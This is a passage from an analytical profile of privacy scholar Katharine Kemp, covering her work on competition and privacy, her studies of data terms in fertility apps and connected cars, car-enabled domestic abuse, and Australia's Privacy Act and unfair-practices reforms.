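Bamberger and Corren accept that the two aims sometimes coincide. The German Facebook case limited how Facebook could combine data, and in 2020 Google promised not to use health data from Fitbit devices for advertising in order to get approval to buy Fitbit. But they argue that even in such cases, authorities think of privacy too narrowly, as a matter of consent and consumer choice, and protect it only where this makes the market for surveillance more competitive.

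The criticism is most damaging to Kemp's support for data portability, because moving data usually leaves copies in two places. Kemp foresaw part of the problem when she warned that companies would use portability to collect more data, and she suggested pairing it with a right to make the old company erase its copy. Bamberger and Corren doubt that erasure would solve this, because firms often don't comply with deletion requests.

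Her other proposals are easier to defend because they do not require anyone to share data. It is less certain that authorities would apply them well. The European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 without restrictions on data, after the companies indicated that they could not feasibly combine their users' records. It later found that Facebook had misled it and fined the company €110 million, but it did not reopen the approval. Kemp could cite this as a reason to take privacy more seriously in merger reviews, but Bamberger and Corren could also cite it as an example of the risk of relying on a competition authority to protect privacy.

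The deeper disagreement is about whether companies would compete on privacy if consumers could see the terms. Kemp thinks concealment is a large part of what stops them. Bamberger and Corren think such competition is unrealistic while the law supports an economy built on surveillance, and they want rules that directly limit what companies may collect and use. If they are right, making the terms visible would not be enough. But Kemp has also called for stronger privacy and consumer law, so she could accept their main recommendation without abandoning her own.

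### Privacy as a justification, and AI

The two aims can also conflict when a powerful firm protects privacy. The professional networking site LinkedIn blocked a smaller company, hiQ, from automatically copying information from its members' public profiles. LinkedIn said it was protecting its members, while hiQ said LinkedIn was shutting out a competitor. An American court sided with hiQ, which it thought would probably go out of business otherwise. The judge also noted that LinkedIn let other companies see members' data without the members' knowledge, as Bamberger and Corren recount.

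In 2020, Kemp observed that a dominant firm's strict privacy terms might be real competition on quality or a pretext for excluding others. She returned to the subject in a 2025 chapter on privacy as a justification for a powerful firm's conduct. Douglas (2021) proposed in *The New Antitrust/Data Privacy Law Interface* that courts and authorities accommodate both privacy and competition law when the two conflict. The International Competition Network's *Competition law enforcement at the intersection between competition and privacy* (2024) advises policymakers to encourage firms to compete on privacy, but accepts that some conflicts will remain.

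Kemp has since written about AI foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. In her earlier work on concealed data practices, she mentioned AI only briefly, as one reason companies want to collect so much data.

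## Her studies of apps and cars, and her part in the privacy debate

Since 2023, Kemp has studied whole product categories, mainly by reading what the most popular brands tell Australian customers about their data. Her theory of concealed data practices had relied on individual cases such as HealthEngine, so a critic could object that she had picked the worst ones. She has used the results of these broader studies to argue for changes to the Privacy Act and consumer law.

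### Fertility apps

Fertility apps help people track their periods, try to conceive or follow a pregnancy. Kemp (2023), in *Your Body Our Data*, examined 12 of the most popular in Australia between January and March 2023. She read each app's privacy policy and the developer's website, then went through the app on both iPhone and Android. The consumer group CHOICE released her analysis on 22 March, as Crikey (2023) reported.

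Kemp took the companies' published terms as a proxy for what they did. She did not interview the companies, audit their systems or monitor the data leaving users' phones. Her method therefore makes a company look worse than it is if it never uses a broad permission, and better than it is if it breaks its promises. Broken promises were a reasonable concern, because the US Federal Trade Commission had accused the operator of Flo, one of the 12 apps, of passing health data to Facebook, Google and others for years after promising not to. The operator settled and agreed to an independent audit. The company that now runs Flo advertises that the app has never sold user information or shared it for advertising.

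Users of these apps record details they might otherwise tell only a partner or a doctor, such as when they had sex or whether they miscarried. Ovia's health questionnaire also asked whether users could pay their bills and whether they felt safe at home. In What to Expect, users could join discussion groups on stillbirth or postpartum depression, and the developer's policy listed this activity under "Other Information". Kemp was concerned that companies might treat what they infer from such activity as a mere interest, and so avoid the stricter rules for health information.

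Five of the 12 apps came with a promise not to sell users' data, but the privacy policies of four of them allowed the developer to transfer it in a sale of the business or its assets. Such a sale was a realistic prospect, since the diagnostics company Labcorp had bought Ovia's developer. Kemp thought the promises deserved scrutiny under the law on misleading conduct. A developer could argue that selling a business is different from selling data to a broker. Many users might accept that if they knew about the exception, but it was usually in a later part of the policy, far from the promise.

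The privacy settings could be just as confusing. New users of Pregnancy+ chose between "Gold" and "Silver" membership, which the app described in identical words in January 2023. The explanation of the difference was more than 1,100 words into a 5,500-word privacy notice. Gold members let the developer, Philips, use their phone's advertising identifier, a code that advertisers use to recognise the same phone in different apps. By 21 March, Philips had added a warning that Silver members might see irrelevant advertisements, but it had still not added an explanation of the tracking.

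Six of the 12 apps had terms that allowed research on customers' data by default, and five of the six gave no way to opt out. None of the developers using data for research promised that an ethics committee would oversee it. Clue's terms allowed it to replace an email address with a hash, a string of characters computed from the address, and Clue called the result de-identified. Kemp disagreed, because an organisation that connected the hash to a person would have that person's whole record.

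Some developers also kept data for a long time. By default, Ovia kept it for seven years after a user stopped using the app. Kemp wanted developers to delete data once it had served the user's purpose, and to get separate consent naming each organisation that would receive it.

In *Singled Out* (2024), a survey-based report on data broking, Kemp and Chandni Gupta of the Consumer Policy Research Centre found that many Australians did not understand terms such as "hashed email address" and "advertising ID", which companies use for data that can single out a person without using their name. A survey can measure this confusion, but not how often it leads to harm.

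### Connected cars

A connected car sends and receives data over the internet, often through a companion phone app. The driver can use the app to find the car or cool it before a trip, and the car can call emergency services after a crash. *Driving Blind* (Kemp, 2024) was the first in-depth analysis of the privacy terms for connected cars in Australia. It covered the 15 most popular brands that sold them there, leaving out brands such as Subaru and Isuzu that had no connected models yet.

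Kemp explained in an article reprinted by Insurance Journal (2024) that a buyer had to read an average of three documents per brand, about 14,000 words in total, to find the terms that applied. Some terms were missing, and some policies contained significant errors. Most brands allowed themselves to use data from the car for undefined "marketing" or "research" without express consent. Several had broad arrangements to share data with advertising technology companies, data brokers or AI developers. Most also mentioned giving personal information to insurers, without clear limits on how insurers could use it.

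Kemp can show from the insurance terms that the brands allowed themselves to pass on driving data, but not that any Australian driver has paid a higher premium as a result. The evidence that this happens comes from the United States, where consumers have sued General Motors for giving their driving data to insurers that then charged them more.

Australian law also limits what people can learn from reading terms. The Mozilla Foundation's 2023 study of 25 car brands in the United States found more detail, largely because California and Virginia require companies to disclose who receives personal data and why. Kemp pointed out in The Conversation's *Cars are a privacy nightmare on wheels* that Australia has no such requirement. A vague Australian policy may therefore cover either a harmless practice or a very intrusive one.

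By February 2025, soon after *Driving Blind*, the privacy regulator (the OAIC) had begun preliminary inquiries into connected vehicles, according to Mallesons' *Under the Hood*. In May the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, cited Kemp's word count in a speech at a UNSW workshop, published as the OAIC's *UNSW privacy and security regulation for connected cars workshop*. Kind estimated that the documents would take 45 minutes to an hour to read. She was also concerned about companies passing on data for purposes unrelated to the connected services, and said the OAIC would look into compliance.

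Before the study appeared, the Federal Chamber of Automotive Industries (FCAI), which represents companies distributing 68 vehicle brands, had opposed many of the proposed privacy reforms and promoted its own voluntary code. Kemp dismissed the code as weak. Signatories say only that its principles will "drive their approach", and they face no penalty for ignoring it.

### How car features can help abusers

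Two years later, Kemp moved from studying how companies use car data to how violent partners can use connected cars for abuse. She and Emma Buxton-Namisnyk, a senior lecturer at UNSW, again examined 15 brands in *No Safe Distance*, published in November 2026. The Australian Human Rights Institute and the law faculty had given $15,000 in seed funding to a project on the subject by Kemp, Buxton-Namisnyk and Vanessa Teague of the Australian National University, according to the institute's *Technology facilitated abuse using connected cars*.

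Of the cars examined, 87% allowed remote unlocking or access, and 80% allowed remote light flashing and climate control, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Connected cars pose domestic and family violence risks, UNSW report warns* (2026). In 60%, the app could send an alert when the car left a set area. Some models also let the app's user see who was in or near the car. An abuser could use these features to learn whom a former partner visits, or to frighten her by changing the temperature while she drives. She may not realise what is happening and, even if she does, may be unable to turn the feature off.

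These figures count features, so they show how widely this abuse is possible but not how common it is. But it does happen: Tech Times' *Woman's Abusive Ex Remotely Controlled Her Tesla's Speed, Temperature and Locks* (2026) reported that a Sydney man was convicted of 30 domestic violence offences after he used access to his former partner's Tesla app to change the car's settings and harass her. According to Crivellaro's *Smart cars being weaponised in domestic violence cases*, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, took 400 calls in one year from people seeking help with abuse through smart cars, and another 20,000 enquiries about it. Those numbers cannot give a rate either, because one victim may call several times, many people who ask for information are not victims, and other victims never contact the regulator.

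The abuse also shows a weakness in notice and choice that better-written terms would not fix. The abuser may be the person who set up the account and accepted the terms, putting at risk another driver who never agreed to them.

In *Design failures make smart cars a new weapon for violent partners*, eSafety asked carmakers for an easy way to revoke someone's access during a separation, and for a log of remote commands that a victim could export as evidence. Kemp went further, arguing that some functions are so risky, and their benefits so trivial, that carmakers should not offer them at all. This is a proportionality test, like the one she proposed for section 46, and carmakers could dispute how she applies it. For example, remote unlocking has more than a trivial benefit for a driver who has locked the keys inside. Her argument seems stronger for alerts when a car leaves a set area, although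 some parents of teenage drivers may value those too. The federal government has so far asked companies to do more before it considers new legislation, according to SBS News' *How smart tech can be used as a tool for abuse*.

### Reforming the Privacy Act

Parliament passed a first set of amendments to the Privacy Act in late 2024. They gave the OAIC new enforcement powers and let people sue over serious invasions of privacy, but left out the changes Kemp most wanted. She had asked for a wider definition of personal information, a stricter standard for consent, and a test of whether a data practice is fair even when the customer has agreed to it.

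All three are in the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026*, a draft the government released on 31 August 2026. Submissions closed on 18 September. The draft could still change, and the government had not introduced it to Parliament when the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth described it that month in *Australia's Privacy Act reforms*.

Companies have few duties under the Act for data that falls outside the definition of personal information. Some car brands claimed that certain information "does not, on its own, personally identify" a customer and that they could use it for any purpose. Kemp answered that a map of someone's movements may not include a name, but anyone who knows the person's home and work addresses can tell whose it is. She wants the law to cover identifiers that single a person out, even if a company doesn't know the person's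 name.

The current Act covers information "about" a person who is identified or reasonably identifiable. The Privacy Commissioner said it was unresolved whether a record of speed and braking is about the driver or only about the car. The draft bill would cover information that "relates to" such a person, which Corrs Chambers Westgarth expected to bring in more online identifiers, location data and inferences about behaviour. This is close to what Kemp asked for, but a phone's advertising identifier would count only if its owner is "reasonably identifiable". The bill also defines that phrase, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Consultation Paper* (2026), and much will depend on how courts read it.

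Her most distinctive legal argument relies on existing law. Many companies buy data from brokers to add to their customer records, a practice they call "enrichment", and the developer of What to Expect and BabyCenter reserved the right to do this. In "Australia's Forgotten Privacy Principle", a 2022 paper, Kemp argued that enrichment is probably unlawful under Australian Privacy Principle 3.6, which requires a company to collect personal information from the person concerned unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. She reasoned that a company that already asks its users questions through an app can hardly say that asking one more is impracticable. She suspected that companies go to brokers because the customer might refuse to answer.

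Customers' likely refusal is a poor reason to treat asking them as impracticable, even if refusals would leave many gaps in a company's records, because the rule would then fail when people object. A company could also argue that asking millions of customers would be slow, but the harder problem for Kemp is that nobody had tested her reading. As of 2023, the regulator had never enforced the principle against a company for buying data in this way.

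It may now never do so, because the draft bill would replace the principle that contains the rule, along with two others, according to A&O Shearman's *New rules of engagement* (2026). In their place, the bill would introduce a "fair and reasonable" test with seven factors and a separate requirement of consent for trading in personal information. Rijo's *Australia would force ad tech to get consent before sharing pixels* (2026) reports that the consent rule would also apply to advertising companies that receive data through cookies and pixels (small pieces of code that report a visit to a web page). These changes would remove the legal basis for Kemp's argument but make the practice she objected to harder to defend.

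The fair and reasonable test departs most clearly from notice and choice. Ford writes in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* that a company would have to consider how sensitive the information is, what people would reasonably expect and whether the use is proportionate to its purpose. A fertility app that passed a user's stage of pregnancy to an advertising network could no longer rely on a sentence deep in its privacy policy to justify doing so.

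The FCAI warned that higher privacy standards might keep some models out of Australia, because manufacturers design few cars for such a small market. Kemp replied that other countries are also raising their standards, so this is no reason to exempt vehicles. Her reply is persuasive where foreign rules are similar, but would be less so if Australia adopted requirements that manufacturers faced nowhere else.

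In its earlier review of the Act, the Attorney-General's Department proposed letting people opt out of seeing targeted advertisements, while still allowing platforms to use their data to target similar people. Kemp objected that this would hide the advertisements without stopping the monitoring, which also adds to the risk of a data breach.

### A ban on unfair trade practices

Kemp's other main proposal is to add a general ban on unfair trade practices to consumer law. The law already prohibits misleading and unconscionable conduct, but a company can steer its customers without telling them anything false. Pregnancy+ may be an example. Its "Gold" membership sounded better than the other level and meant more tracking, but a court might not find the label itself misleading. The ban would let the ACCC challenge the design as a whole.

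Business groups have objected that "unfair" is too vague to guide a company in advance and that existing law is enough. The first objection resembles the retailers' complaint about the effects test in section 46, and has some force because persuasion is an ordinary part of selling. In its 2024 proposal, the government tried to narrow the term to conduct that unreasonably distorts or manipulates consumers' decisions and causes them detriment. The federal government promised a ban in October 2024, and federal and state consumer ministers backed one in November 2025. Kemp had argued for a change in this direction since her 2019 fellowship, as had the ACCC and consumer groups.

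### Taking part in public debate

Kemp usually publishes an article for general readers alongside a study, often in *The Conversation*, a site where academics write about their research. These articles are more direct than her academic work. In 2023, she argued that the carmakers' code was meant to comfort consumers without adding to their legal protection. In November 2026, she told *Australasian Lawyer* that carmakers need to recognise how abusers use their products.

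Kemp has also commented on bills before Parliament. In April 2020, the federal government launched COVIDSafe, a phone app that used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby, so health officials could trace people exposed to the virus. Kemp and Graham Greenleaf, a privacy scholar at UNSW, argued that people would trust the app only with strong legal safeguards. When the government published a bill, they objected that the app could collect data on any user who came within Bluetooth range, even for a minute, although officials said they needed data only on close contacts. The law Parliament passed in May 2020 made it an offence to force anyone to use the app but did not limit collection to close contacts.

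Much of her other policy work is in submissions to inquiries. She contributed to joint submissions on AI regulation in 2023 and 2024, to the Productivity Commission (the government's economic advisory body) in 2025, and on the Children's Online Privacy Code in 2026. These are weaker evidence of her own views than her articles, because the contributors had to agree on the text.

In 2023, Kemp called for rules on the technical and organisational measures that companies use to secure data, and the 2024 amendments included them. She also wanted companies to delete data when a customer asks. The Productivity Commission advised against a right to erasure in its 2025 interim report, but the government included one in the 2026 draft. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), the right would apply only to large digital platforms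 such as social media and search services. It would therefore probably not cover most of the fertility apps she studied.

The children's code may cover some of them. Kemp (2023) noted in *Popular fertility apps are engaging in widespread misuse of data* that many fertility apps accept users as young as 13. The Privacy Commissioner has said that the code will set stricter requirements for online services that children use, possibly including connected cars.
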